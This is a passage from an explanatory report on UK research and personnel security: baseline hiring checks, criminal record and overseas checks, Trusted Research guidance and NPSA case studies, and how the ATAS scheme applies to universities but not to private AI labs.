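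The most common weakness in a reference is that the candidate chooses whom the employer contacts. An accomplice can answer the phone number on a CV and pose as "head of personnel" at a company that never existed. NPSA advises employers to find the company in a business directory, obtain contact details independently, and ring to confirm that the referee wrote the reference. Poor-quality paper and spelling mistakes are also reasons for suspicion, though their absence is less reassuring than it once was.

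In 2024, the Scottish technology news site DIGIT reported that North Korean contractors investigated by the security firm Secureworks had vouched for each other, claimed similar jobs, and used matching CVs and email formats. One email thread contained two writing styles, which suggested that several people shared the address. Zhang's recommendations in British Columbia worked in much the same way. A recruiter who reads each file separately will miss this pattern, so it helps to compare the referees, CV layouts and email addresses of everyone who came through the same agency or on the same colleague's recommendation.

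Qualifications need a similar check if the job depends on them. NPSA tells employers to ask the university directly. Higher Education Degree Datacheck, a paid service, verifies British degrees and lists bogus institutions. For foreign qualifications, employers can get advice from UK ENIC, the national recognition agency. A genuine certificate may still be worthless, because "degree mills" sell degrees for little or no study and "accreditation mills" sell them false accreditation. The employer needs to confirm both that the candidate has the degree and that the institution had authority to award it.

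Departments should also obtain references or other evidence when gaps in a candidate's employment history total six months or more in the last three years, so three separate gaps of two months would count. An employer may set a stricter limit, and one with sensitive posts probably should, because under BPSS a candidate could hide a five-month job that ended in dismissal, or a short appointment at a foreign military institute, by calling the period a break.

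Participating government bodies also check recruits against the Internal Fraud Hub, a list of civil servants whom a department dismissed for fraud, or would have dismissed if they had not resigned. A private company copying BPSS can ask a former employer why someone left, but has no such list to search if the employer declines to say.

### Criminal record

For the official check on unspent convictions, the candidate needs a basic certificate from DBS, Disclosure Scotland or, in Northern Ireland, AccessNI.

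The distinction between spent and unspent convictions comes from the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974. Each sentence has a rehabilitation period, and the conviction becomes spent when that period ends if the offender has no further convictions during it. The law then generally requires employers to treat the person as if the offence had never happened. The length of the period depends on the sentence, not the type of crime, so recent fines for theft and computer misuse would take the same time to become spent. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own periods. The periods for England and Wales changed in October 2023, after NPSA published its guide, so employers should not rely on the guide's table.

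Employers can also ask about spent convictions for some exempt jobs, including certain posts that involve national security or law enforcement. An ordinary commercial employer cannot claim the exemption just because it considers its work important. It also cannot avoid the rule by making candidates request their own police files and hand them over, and NPSA warns that employers who do this face a fine.

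A basic certificate shows a candidate's record only as it stood on the day of issue, and under BPSS the employer decides whether to accept one more than 90 days old. The certificate usually goes to the candidate, who could alter it before passing it on, but the employer can receive it directly if the candidate consents. The employer must also compare its details with the identity documents, but someone living under a stolen identity will still have a genuine certificate showing the victim's clean record. A spy or thief who has never been convicted will also have a clean certificate, as will anyone whose convictions are all spent.

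The certificate also omits foreign convictions, because the disclosure bodies draw on British sources such as the Police National Computer. A researcher convicted of fraud in another country could therefore receive a blank certificate.

If the British certificate is not enough for this reason, BPSS requires the employer to obtain an overseas police record check. NPSA publishes instructions for 63 countries, and the Home Office has guidance for others. In many countries only the individual can apply. Countries define crimes differently, and some delete convictions after a time, so a clean certificate from one country may mean more than a clean one from another.

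### Time spent abroad

If someone has lived overseas for six months or more in the last three years, BPSS requires the employer to obtain at least one further piece of evidence. This can be proof of residence, a police certificate, or a reference from a foreign employer, a foreign university or a British body based in that country, such as an embassy. Where appropriate, the employer should also contact embassies or consulates to confirm dates from passports and work permits.

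Any one of these documents may satisfy the standard, but each provides different evidence. A lease shows where somebody lived but not how they behaved, an employer's reference covers their time at work, and a police certificate shows convictions but not employment. An employer can therefore meet the standard with a weak check, and one filling a sensitive post should ask for both a reference and a police certificate from each country where the candidate spent six months or more.

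NPSA suggests using bank statements to show where a person was spending money, and asking character referees to state when and where they met the candidate. Passport stamps help with some countries but are often missing for travel within Europe. In many European countries, workers receive an official written reference when they leave a job, or have a government labour book that records every post they have held. An employer that insists on its own reference form may wait weeks for information the candidate already has. NPSA wants the employer to independently verify whatever the candidate provides.

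### A worked example over 36 months

Suppose a London AI company makes a provisional offer to an engineer who grew up, studied and first worked in India. Three years ago she moved to Zurich, where she worked for 13 months. She then travelled outside Britain for two months, worked in Singapore for 13 months, and has worked in London for the last eight months. These periods account for all 36 months, only eight of which she spent in Britain.

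Her Indian passport establishes her name, date of birth and nationality. As expected, an electronic search will find only a few months of British addresses and perhaps one bank account. She has an eVisa, so the company enters her share code, compares the photograph with her face, and checks whether her permission allows her to take this job. The result is up to date and reliable, but it doesn't cover what she did in Zurich or Singapore.

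The other checks reach different parts of her history.

| Period | Employment check | Criminal record check | Evidence of time abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, before the 36 months | None required | A British certificate cannot show convictions there | None required |
| Zurich, months 1 to 13 | Reference from the Swiss employer | Police certificate, if the company obtains one | Reference, lease or work permit |
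| Travelling, months 14 and 15 | No evidence required | None in practice | Passport stamps, if the company asks |
| Singapore, months 16 to 28 | Reference from the Singaporean employer | Police certificate, if the company obtains one | Reference, lease or work permit |
| London, months 29 to 36 | PAYE record or reference | Basic certificate from DBS | Not applicable |

Much depends on the words "if the company obtains one". References from Zurich and Singapore would verify her jobs and satisfy the rule on overseas residence, so a hurried recruiter could add the DBS certificate and mark the file complete. But that certificate covers Britain, where she has spent less than a quarter of the period. This is probably not sufficient evidence, and on a fair reading of BPSS the company should ask for police certificates from both countries.

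BPSS requires no evidence for her two months of travel because her gaps total less than six months. The travel would exceed the 31-day limit in BS 7858, so a company using that standard would ask for tickets, bank statements or similar evidence. If she had really spent those weeks on a short contract for a rival laboratory, the company might find out by following BS 7858, but would probably never ask under BPSS.

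The largest omission is her life in India. BPSS requires no employment reference from there, no proof of residence and no account of who paid for her education, because all of it happened more than three years ago. The company could ask for an Indian police certificate, but the rule on overseas residence would not prompt it to. The five-year history under BS 7858 would cover her last two years in India, and a ten-year history would cover her last seven. NPSA's medium level would also require the company to verify her most recent degree, even an old one from an Indian university.

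None of this is a reason to suspect the engineer from India. The employment check covers only the last three years for a British candidate too, but any earlier unspent British conviction would still appear on the DBS certificate. For the engineer, the certificate covers only her eight months of UK residence, so a serious conviction from her twenties could be missing from every document in the file.

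## Applying Trusted Research guidance to staff and visitors

Under the Trusted Research guidance, the company hiring the engineer from India would start with questions that BPSS would not prompt: who else she answers to, who funds her, and whether her new work would interest a foreign state. An honest researcher with a clean record can still have a contract with a foreign institute that conflicts with the new job.

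Most of the guidance concerns collaborations between institutions. CPNI's *Trusted Research Guidance for Academics*, an early edition from before CPNI became NPSA, has 51 pages, of which only four deal mainly with visiting researchers, staff abroad and travel. The rest covers subjects such as contracts, intellectual property, export control and cyber security. Much of it still applies to individuals, because an employer can ask a recruit the same questions about funding and obligations that it would ask a partner institution. A foreign-ties review assesses a person's contacts, funding, obligations and travel connected with a foreign state, not their nationality.

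### Identifying sensitive work

The first step is to examine the research, before assessing any staff or visitors. CPNI tells researchers to identify the "crown jewels" of their work, and notes that most research has no sensitive application. Research may be sensitive if it could lead to a patent or a product, has military as well as civilian uses, needs an export licence, or relies on personal data such as medical records. Researchers should also consider whether a hostile state's armed forces could benefit from the results, or whether a government could use them for surveillance and repression.

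NPSA's role-based risk assessment also starts from a list of assets, but its worked example is about harm to the employer. The Trusted Research questions also cover harm to other people. For example, a facial recognition project with little commercial value to a university might be very useful to a foreign police force.

This step also limits how many people have to answer personal questions. If a department has one sensitive project with six people on it, only those six and anyone else who can open the project's files need a foreign-ties review. A department that skips the step has to question everyone, question nobody, or choose whom to question by nationality.

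### Visitors whom nobody recorded

CPNI presents questions about a visitor's background as part of the university's duty of care. The host should understand the visitor's previous work and continuing obligations well enough to help the visitor avoid a conflict of interest. The host would therefore have to ask who employs the visitor at home, who is paying for the stay, and what the visitor has promised to report or bring back. Visitors are more likely to mention an awkward obligation if they expect help rather than an accusation.

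A university cannot apply the guidance to visitors it does not know about. CPNI describes a university that discovered a large number of people with access to its buildings and network whom it had never recorded as staff. Many were researchers at overseas institutions who had approached individual academics informally and come for short placements at their own expense. They had not applied for the right visas for the research they were doing.

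The arrangement avoided most of the questions a university would normally ask. Nobody made a job offer, so nothing prompted the personnel department to start its checks. The university received no grant for the placements, so the research office had no funder to examine. A researcher who pays for a placement may be keen, but a foreign employer or government may be covering the cost, so the host should ask who is paying.

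CPNI's remedy is for the university to record as either staff or students everyone who works on its research and has access to its facilities and network, including people on short attachments. The simplest way to enforce this is to refuse a pass or network account until the record exists. A university can look for people who already have access but no record by comparing its active accounts with its lists of staff and students.

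The host should also look into the institution that sends a visitor. In another of CPNI's examples, an overseas university offered substantial funding for facial recognition research and promised to sponsor two research fellows. The British university examined the finances and the export rules in depth, but apparently not the partner's other work. A year later, a newspaper described the partner's work for its country's military and police on surveillance and the repression of dissent. The details were already well publicised, so an internet search would probably have found them.

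### Declaring conflicts of interest

A researcher has a conflict of interest when an outside commitment or payment could interfere with their duty to an employer or funder. CPNI wants researchers to tell existing sponsors about new commitments. Researchers can sometimes resolve the conflict by giving the new collaboration a related but different focus.

NPSA's *Implementation Scenario Videos*, short films based on real events at British universities, include two cases in which the outcome depends on a declaration. In the first, a researcher had government funding to study genome editing for new medicines. A senior employee of a foreign company's British subsidiary offered extra money and laboratory space through an informal "talent plan", a scheme for recruiting researchers, and said there was no need to notify the university. The researcher accepted and introduced many colleagues to the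 company over the next three months. When the government funder found out, it withdrew its money. The company then offered to pay for work on enhancing human physical and cognitive performance, which the researcher also accepted.

In the second case, a professor of advanced materials gave a lecture abroad, and an official from the host country's science ministry asked for a private meeting. The ministry wanted to replicate the professor's research and facilities. The professor, who was bound by a non-disclosure agreement with a British defence company, did not discuss the specifics but agreed to become a consultant in return for travel expenses and an initial £5,000. After a voluntary disclosure, the professor had to meet HMRC, which enforces export controls.

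No check before employment would have found either tie, because both began after the researchers were established in their posts. Declarations therefore need repeating, perhaps every year and whenever someone takes on new funding. A useful form would ask about:

- other jobs and affiliations, including unpaid ones;
- grants and scholarships, with any duty to return home, report or share results;
- membership of a talent plan, or an offer to join one;
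- fees, travel expenses, equipment or laboratory space from outside;
- any confidentiality agreement that prevents a full answer.

A form will not reveal a tie that someone is determined to hide, but it could have helped the genome researcher. The company had told the researcher there was nothing to notify, and a form that mentioned laboratory space would have contradicted that. NPSA treats such an assurance as a warning sign, since a reliable partner should not ask a researcher to conceal an affiliation.

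### Separating projects

A declared tie does not have to end an appointment. CPNI suggests separating the network access, information and potentially people for some areas of research, so that one partner cannot see work that another is paying for. A visiting fellow with obligations to a foreign institute could then join an open project without access to a sensitive project's files.

Sponsors may want to know about such arrangements. CPNI describes a university that met its long-term sponsors about once a quarter, with security always on the agenda. They discussed who was working on each project, personnel changes, and visiting fellows working on closely related topics.

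Separation fails if researchers move the data themselves. In another NPSA film, a British postdoctoral researcher funded by a UK police force was using AI to identify crime and terrorism in CCTV footage. A professor overseas suggested sharing the work on a platform built by the professor's university, and the researcher put the force's bulk personal data there. A newspaper then alleged that the overseas university had supplied its country's police with AI that could support mass surveillance of minorities. When the researcher tried to remove the data, the overseas university had cut off access. The police force withdrew its funding from several projects. Nothing in the researcher's background would have predicted this, so the protection had to come from a rule about where staff may store data.

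### Travel and departures

CPNI advises researchers to learn the local laws before a trip, decide what they may discuss, and check that any payment for attending will not breach a contract or create a conflict of interest. If someone presses them for more information, they should be polite but firm, and report anything suspicious afterwards. NPSA adds that it may be safer to take a "clean" device with no research files, because carrying information abroad can breach export controls even if the traveller shows it to no one. For longer postings, the university should agree how often to contact the person and whom they should call if something goes wrong.

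NPSA's most serious case involves a semiconductor researcher who had moved to a British university from a country with an authoritarian government. During a business trip home, that government reportedly told the researcher that they would not be returning to Britain. The university heard nothing more, and the researcher officially remained an employee. Two weeks after the researcher left, the university's IT team found that someone had used the researcher's credentials to download sensitive data to the same overseas location. The researcher now works with that country's military on similar research.

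It is still unclear whether the researcher cooperated willingly, acted under duress or had their password stolen. A foreign-ties review might have identified the risk, but it could not have predicted which of these would happen. Restricting the account during the trip, or suspending it when the researcher failed to make contact, could have prevented the downloads in all three cases. NPSA's list of remedies is incomplete because it consists mainly of things the researcher could have done, such as seeking advice before travelling and choosing a strong password, which would do little to stop a complicit researcher.

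For ordinary departures, CPNI advises deciding what the university and its sponsors expect when the work ends, particularly on confidentiality. This is best agreed at the start, while the researcher still wants the job. The university also needs to close accounts and recover devices on the last day, but it has no official end date for visitors it hasn't recorded.

### The Trusted Research Evaluation Framework

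The guidance for academics gives advice but no way to measure progress. NPSA later produced a tool to do this and presented it to 24 leading universities in April 2024 (NPSA, *Trusted Research Evaluation Framework*, 2024). The framework has criteria at three levels: foundation, intermediate and developed. The criteria most directly about people cover recruitment, visitors, contracts and exits.

A university can be at different levels for different subjects, such as recruitment and visitors. One with thorough recruitment checks but no register of visitors would have a specific gap to close, and CPNI's example of unrecorded visitors shows why a good recruitment score should not hide it. But the levels describe an institution's procedures, so a university could reach the highest one without knowing whether it had ever stopped a theft.

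The framework also allows extra provisions for "high-risk" jurisdictions, which each institution defines for itself. This lets a university with a large semiconductor laboratory be stricter than an art school, but the same applicant could face extra questions at one university and none at another. An institution can easily end up using a list of countries to screen people by nationality, so one that adopts a list should apply it to the source of a person's funding and obligations. A British researcher with a grant from a listed country would then answer the extra questions, while a citizen of that country who left as a child and has no remaining ties would not.

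### How universities apply the guidance

University procedures put more emphasis on partners than on appointments. University of Glasgow's *Due Diligence Assessments* begins with the questions of why a partner wants to work with the researcher, and whether the two already know each other or the approach is a "cold call". Glasgow also warns that even an old friend may present a different risk after changing employer or location. Both points are useful for appointments. Academics could have asked the same questions of the self-funded visitors who approached them, and the warning about old friends is a reason to review existing staff as well as newcomers.

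The University of Essex's *Trusted Research Policy and Process* lets the university turn down a partner if it cannot sufficiently reduce a significant risk. Essex bases its policy on three areas of law: the National Security and Investment Act, under which the government can scrutinise certain acquisitions; export control; and the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), under which the Foreign Office screens some foreign nationals before they study or research sensitive subjects. Only ATAS mainly concerns individuals, and it does not cover British citizens.

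Some universities place the duty on staff generally. Northeastern University London's *Trusted Research and Knowledge Exchange* (2025) requires staff to assess their own work, collaborators and funders, and to address the risk of malicious interference. This gives the assessment to the people who know the research best, but it also relies on them to report collaborators they may like and need.

Central oversight can catch risks that individuals miss. When the University of Bristol (2023) reviewed its checks on outside organisations, it found that these checks had developed separately in research, education, donations, finance and procurement. Different offices reached contradictory decisions, and nobody noticed when risks accumulated. Recruitment was not among the five areas. A university with the same arrangement could approve a donation, a research contract and a visiting fellow from one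 foreign institute without anyone considering the three together.

### Government advice and foreign interference

Universities with a difficult case can consult the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT), a government service for research institutions. The government set it up in 2021 and opened its advice service in March 2022. By March 2026 it had 19 staff, 13 of them advisers, and had worked with more than 155 institutions, according to the UK government's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). Advisers had recorded over 3,800 contacts, or about six a year for each institution, and managed more than 500 cases. Artificial intelligence was among the topics they advised on most.

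The most common named issues were export control, governance and policies, and the National Security and Investment Act. Staff appointments are not listed, although some may fall under the two vaguest categories, "specific queries" and "other". RCAT seems mainly to advise on rules and partners, and a university should not expect it to vet a job applicant.

In February 2026, the UK government issued separate guidance, *Protecting UK higher education from foreign interference*, prepared with NPSA. It defines interference as a foreign state's attempts to affect a university's decisions or activities by deceptive, corrupt, coercive or criminal means. Open attempts at persuasion are legitimate influence, which the government describes as a normal part of international relations. The guidance also points universities to a separate scheme for registering foreign influence.

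One of the government's examples is a foreign state trying to influence staff appointments. The state may target a member of the interview panel without the candidate knowing, so a university filling a sensitive post should ask panel members to declare their own ties. It should also be wary if a funder wants to choose the person whose salary it pays.

The guidance also treats staff and students as possible victims. A foreign state may try to monitor, silence or punish people at a British university, and some crimes of this kind count as "transnational repression". Anyone with a concern should tell the university's security function, and the university's nominated contact can take questions about international research to RCAT. A researcher whose family is under pressure in their home country will report it only if they expect protection, and would probably keep quiet if colleagues who reported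 such pressure had lost their projects.

### How far universities have adapted

The ARMA survey in which 84% of research organisations had begun to adapt comes from a study published in March 2023. In July 2026, NPSA and NCSC still displayed the figure without its date. In the same survey, only 33% believed they had finished adapting, according to University of Stirling's *Report recommends new resource for researchers involved in international collaborations*, but NPSA and NCSC left this out. Neither source states how many organisations answered. *Complex Collaborations* (Marwaha, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the study as a nine-month project with a £99,000 grant, covering export control and investment law as well as Trusted Research. The 84% therefore shows that many institutions had started to respond to a broad set of rules, but not how many had changed how they recruit.

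More recent evidence points to some progress. In 2023 and again in 2025, RCAT surveyed institutions it already worked with, and found that they rated themselves as more confident and had more formal policies. But these institutions had chosen to engage with RCAT and were assessing themselves. Research Professional News reported that the universities furthest ahead had paid for dedicated central staff, while many others were short of money and still deciding whether to do so.

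ARMA also estimated that due diligence cost the sector between £9.5 million and £10.8 million a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Research security checks ‘cost universities £11 million a year’* (2023). It found that 63% of institutions spent up to £50,000 a year, and one in five spent between £50,000 and £100,000. CPNI puts the total research income of British universities at £8.2 billion in 2017–18, so even the higher estimate is about 0.13% of that.

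The cost is modest, but the work falls on small teams. One research manager described "drowning" in compliance, and another said people were giving up projects because they could not complete the checks in time. ARMA proposed a national exchange where universities could share what they had learned about overseas partners. Respondents expected it to make the checks 46% more efficient, though this is a forecast by people who wanted the service.

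### The Turing Institute's study of AI research

In April 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* with academics from Cardiff. The report found that awareness of the risks was uneven and that researchers had little incentive to follow the government's guidance, according to Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025). Checks on foreign partners were slow, and academics had to make them without a clear view of current threats.

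The incentives often favour openness. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*, journals may reject a paper if its authors do not release their data and code, while nobody has to follow the security guidance. An academic who wants advice may have to deal with several government departments. Scarce funding also tempts some academics to accept money from dubious sources, or better-paid jobs at organisations that could exploit their knowledge. This suggests that decent pay and secure contracts for staff reduce a risk that background checks can only try to detect.

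The study also casts doubt on CPNI's first step. CPNI regards researchers as "ideally placed" to judge who might want their work and why. The Turing researchers found this hard to do for early-stage research, whose uses are difficult to foresee. In AI, a method developed for one purpose may be useful for many others, so a laboratory that classifies its projects only once will probably get some of them wrong.

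The study made 13 recommendations. Several would change incentives: research security training for new staff and postgraduate researchers as a condition of grant funding, grants for security work from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, the main public funder), standard terms for government grants, and an effort with journals to reduce the bias towards publicly available research. Others would make checks easier or better informed. The government would give regular guidance on high-risk foreign institutions, expand RCAT and publish case studies of threats it had disrupted. Universities would share a central record of risks and decisions. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* adds risk assessments of AI research before publication. The study also proposed committees to help researchers judge risks, and measures to bring more young people into academic research.

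Tying training to grants is the most promising of these ideas, because researchers who ignore voluntary guidance still follow their funders' requirements. UKRI already requires enhanced due diligence for work it funds in the 17 areas of the economy that the National Security and Investment Act covers (UKRI, *Trusted research and innovation*). The central record needs more care, because if it named individuals as well as institutions, one university's unproven suspicion could affect all of a researcher's later applications.

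### Academic freedom

Some academics object to the whole approach. In an interview with Times Higher Education, the higher education scholar Simon Marginson argued that governments cannot control geopolitics by regulating science. He said that knowledge reaches armed forces through open publication, and that trying to prevent this would damage science beyond repair. Marginson accepted that universities can separate research with a direct military use, but wanted a firm limit to stop the security services going further.

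CPNI answers that researchers can "publish and protect" by holding back the sensitive or patentable part of a project and publishing the rest. Export controls do not apply to research already in the public domain. This approach is reasonable for a new material with one obvious military use, but it is harder to apply to AI, where a hospital and an army may use the same model. Marginson's line between military and other research would therefore leave much of the difficult work open.

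Foreign states can also threaten academic freedom. In April 2024 three Chinese officials threatened employees of Sheffield Hallam University and demanded that the university stop a research project. Neil Ashdown describes the case in *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security*, a commentary published by the defence think tank RUSI. Staff have a better chance of finishing their research if they report such pressure early and their university is prepared to resist it.

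Ashdown argues that academics underestimate the danger. One study found that only a minority saw research as under threat and that most were largely satisfied with how they managed the risks. The study concluded that the threat was exaggerated, while Ashdown concluded that the government had failed to communicate it. Neither conclusion follows from a survey of opinion. A count of incidents would help, but universities and the government rarely publicise them. *State Threats and Universities* (2025), from Coventry University, collects accounts of incidents and near misses from interviews with British universities. These cases show that the threat exists and how it works, but not how often it occurs.

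Ashdown also worries that many universities have put research security into compliance departments, where it can become a matter of completing forms. The government was preparing its first national research security strategy when the commentary appeared in late 2025, and Ashdown wanted the strategy to make serious security a condition of specialising in sensitive fields.

The law limits how far security concerns can affect appointments. Scottish universities must ensure that a person's use of academic freedom does not harm an appointment they hold or seek. A panel may ask a candidate about a contract with a foreign ministry, but it should not mark the candidate down for defending that ministry's policies in print.

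### Suspicion of Chinese researchers

The other main objection is that research security turns into suspicion of Chinese people. Hu (2026), in *Security screening undermines UK universities’ EDI proclamations*, describes a visit to a British university three years earlier. Nationals of China, Iran, North Korea and several other countries had to complete a declaration about ATAS before they could activate an email account. The requirement applied even in the art history department, where more than 80% of the new doctoral students at one induction session were Chinese. Hu calls this discriminatory, and also futile because the government had already screened people where necessary.

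The example is one visitor's account of one university, but it shows a flaw in filters based on nationality. Chinese art students were stopped although they had no access to sensitive technology, while Hu, who works in China, was let through without questions because Hu is Singaporean. Hu was no threat either, but a physicist with the same nationality and ties to China would also have passed.

Suspicion also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Laurenceson and Sun (2026) interviewed senior scientists of Chinese background in Australia, many of them citizens or permanent residents for decades. Some had been smeared as disloyal in the media for working with colleagues in China, although they had broken no laws. Australia would lose a good deal if such people left, since about a quarter of its roughly 300 researchers on a prominent list of the most cited in 2025 were of Chinese background.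 In the Netherlands, van der Molen, who advises the University of Twente on these controls, reports that they are starting to affect whether scientists from high-risk countries can work on sensitive technology at the university of their choice.

Defenders of research security can reply that the threat comes from states, not ethnic groups, and that the Sheffield Hallam case involved Chinese officials. They can also point out that the rules have not ended collaboration with China, since NPSA and NCSC report that British research collaborations with China grew by 34.7% between 2018 and 2021, compared with 8.2% for those with the United States. But most of that period came before the newer rules took effect, and a national total does not show how individual researchers were treated.

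Institutions should ask everyone who joins a sensitive project, including British citizens, the same questions about funding, employers and obligations. The review will still affect people who have studied or worked in China more than others, because more of them will have something to declare. They will have good reason to declare it only if the usual result is a conversation or a limit on access, and refusal is rare.

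## Government rules that screen or restrict foreign researchers

The Trusted Research guidance is voluntary, but universities must comply with several laws on foreign researchers and foreign states. Under the main one, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), Foreign Office officials screen individual researchers before they start work. Export control, the National Security Act 2023 and the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS) prohibit certain acts or require people to report them, but do not involve officials screening recruits in advance.

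### Who needs an ATAS certificate

ATAS is meant to stop people from acquiring knowledge in Britain that could help develop weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional arms. Foreign researchers who come to work or visit have needed ATAS certificates since May 2021, according to the University of Cambridge's *What is ATAS?*. A Foreign Office minister called ATAS "a national security vetting process" in a Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 13th January 2026* (2026), but it does not lead to a security clearance. A successful researcher receives permission to do one piece of research at one institution.

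Whether a researcher needs an ATAS certificate depends first on nationality. The *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* exempts citizens of 38 countries: all the EU states, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Citizens of other countries, including India and China, need one if their visa and their work fall within the scheme. The Foreign Office's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, also exempts people with indefinite leave to remain in Britain, and dual nationals who hold a passport from an exempt country with a UK visa linked to it.

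In a 2023 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government said it did not publish decisions by country because the scheme is "country-agnostic". That description is hard to reconcile with a list of 38 exempt nationalities. The list also has the weakness Hu found in university filters, because it ignores where a person has worked and who has paid them.

### Whether AI and computer science count

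The certificate requirement covers research in AI, computer science, mathematics, software engineering and information technology, but not taught master's degrees in these subjects. The list for taught courses has only seven subjects, such as physics, materials science and aeronautical engineering. A student could therefore take a taught master's in AI without a certificate but would need one to stay for a doctorate.

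For employees, the job must also have one of 21 occupation codes and include research at PhD level or above. The codes cover scientists, engineers, research managers and "other researchers", but not programmers or IT staff. A university would need a certificate for a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning on a Skilled Worker visa, but probably not for the software engineer who runs the computers that researcher uses to train models, even if the engineer can read every file.

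### What the Foreign Office examines

Applicants apply online for free. They list their studies, past and current jobs, publications and whoever is paying for their stay, and explain any gaps in employment. They also name two referees, ideally people they have known for more than three years, normally including one from their home country. Researchers add a statement of their planned research, agreed with the institution, and a personal statement about their ambitions.

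Officials compare these answers with academic and official records and with any earlier applications. They refuse anyone who gives false information, and they treat unexplained inconsistencies as false information. Applicants may use AI tools to improve their wording, but not to invent details. The minister said complex cases may need additional security checks, some of which neither the Foreign Office nor the Home Office controls, but did not say what those checks involve.

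This check is better than BPSS in one respect, because it covers a person's whole career and the source of their money. The engineer in the earlier example would have to account for her years in India.

Researchers need a new certificate, however, if they change employer or job title, or if the content of their project changes. Officials assess the research as the applicant describes it at the start. This is a particular weakness in AI, where the Turing Institute's study found that the uses of early-stage work are hard to foresee.

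### Waiting times and refusals

The Foreign Office tells applicants to expect to wait at least 30 working days, and longer for complex cases or between April and August. It offers no fast track. The Home Office's guide for employers, *Workers and Temporary Workers*, gives a minimum of two weeks, or three between April and September. The longer figure is the better one for employers to plan around, because the Foreign Office runs the scheme.

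Most applicants get an answer within the standard time. Between 1 January and 13 November 2025 the Foreign Office received 33,945 applications, of which 670, or about 2%, took longer than 30 working days, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, told the Commons that delays had lasted up to six months and had affected the start dates of a tenth of the university's ATAS students. Both accounts can be true, because even a six-week wait can make someone miss the start of a course or a grant. Chamberlain had also heard from the Russell Group of universities that large companies had left university-led projects because they could not wait for approvals.

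Applications roughly doubled, from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025. The refusal rates below are based on the 2025 decisions in the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Applicants | Approved | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| Researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| Total | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

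The Foreign Office refused researchers nearly twice as often as students. This may be because researchers do more advanced work or have longer careers in which officials could find a problem, but the government does not publish reasons. Those refused may include honest applicants who submitted incomplete forms, so the number of refusals does not show how many applicants were dangerous. A refused applicant can appeal, apply to a different institution, or reapply for the same research after 90 days.

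### Why a private lab is outside the scheme

In January 2025 the Foreign Office added a sentence to its guidance limiting ATAS to employers that also hold a student sponsor licence. The change is visible in the tracked version kept by govdiff's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. The limit is still in force, and it is more than a line of guidance, because the Immigration Rules contain it too. The Home Office's guide for employers lists five conditions and explains that a worker needs no certificate unless all of them are true:

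- the employer is licensed to sponsor students as well as workers;
- the worker's nationality is not exempt;
- the worker is coming on one of the listed visas, such as Skilled Worker or Scale-up;
- the job has a listed occupation code;
- the job includes research at PhD level or above in a listed subject.

Universities hold student sponsor licences because they admit foreign students. An AI company ordinarily has no reason to hold one, so its researchers don't need a certificate, regardless of their nationality or how sensitive their work is.

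Suppose a university and a private lab each offer the engineer from India a job doing the same machine learning research on a Skilled Worker visa. The university must make sure she obtains a certificate, which would take six weeks or more while officials examined her career and funding. If it wrongly declares that she doesn't need one, the Home Office will consider revoking its licence. At the lab, she could start as soon as she had her visa and the lab had finished its own checks, without any official considering whether her research could help a foreign weapons programme.

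The government can also make ATAS a condition of a visa, which requires the holder to get a certificate before starting research. For employees, this condition likewise applies only to research at a licensed student sponsor.

The ATAS rules don't stop a lab from hiring a researcher who has just been refused a certificate by the Foreign Office for the same work at a university. The Home Office learns of the refusal and could still reject a visa application on its own grounds, such as deception. The lab would normally learn of the refusal only from the applicant, because the Foreign Office sends its decision to the applicant, the university and the immigration authorities. Labs should ask recruits whether they have ever applied for an ATAS certificate and what the outcome was, and treat a refusal as a reason to find out more.

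A lab has no obvious way to join the scheme voluntarily. It could ask a recruit from a British university to show an old certificate, but many recruits will never have needed one, and a certificate would prove only that officials once approved a particular project.

Universities can also hire some foreign researchers without ATAS. Holders of a Global Talent visa, which is for leading researchers and other specialists, need no certificate for employment. Ingham (2026) reports in *More than 100 companies added to Global Talent visa host list* that an expansion of the visa now lets companies including AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover host researchers. Established researchers are the most likely to qualify, and they may also have the most to learn from an advanced laboratory.

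The government's own reasoning makes it difficult to see why a frontier lab should be exempt from ATAS when a university computer science department is not. The minister defended the scheme in January by saying, "Once sensitive knowledge is shared, it cannot be recovered." This is equally true of knowledge shared in a company's office. The exemption does have some justification, since ATAS is about weapons, companies have their own commercial reasons to guard their research, and extending the scheme would bring the delays that universities complain about.

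Reform of ATAS does not appear imminent. ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the government told universities to stop working with a Chinese research institute that MI5 considers a front for spying. MI5 warned that research funded through the institute could assist Chinese espionage, according to IBTimes UK's *MI5 Issues Rare Public Alert* (2026). When asked whether the alert would lead to changes in ATAS, a minister said on 26 October that none were currently planned and that universities remained responsible for checking their collaborations (UK Parliament, *China General Technology Research Institute*, 2026). ATAS would be a poor remedy for this problem anyway, because a British professor can accept foreign research money without applying for a certificate.

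### Visitors and defence-funded researchers

A visiting academic can apply for a visa before obtaining an ATAS certificate but must have the certificate before any research begins, and the host must check it. Cambridge tells its departments that visitors need a certificate to collaborate on research in a listed field or to pursue their own during a sabbatical, but not to attend conferences, meetings or workshops. A private lab without a student sponsor licence can host the same visitor without a certificate.

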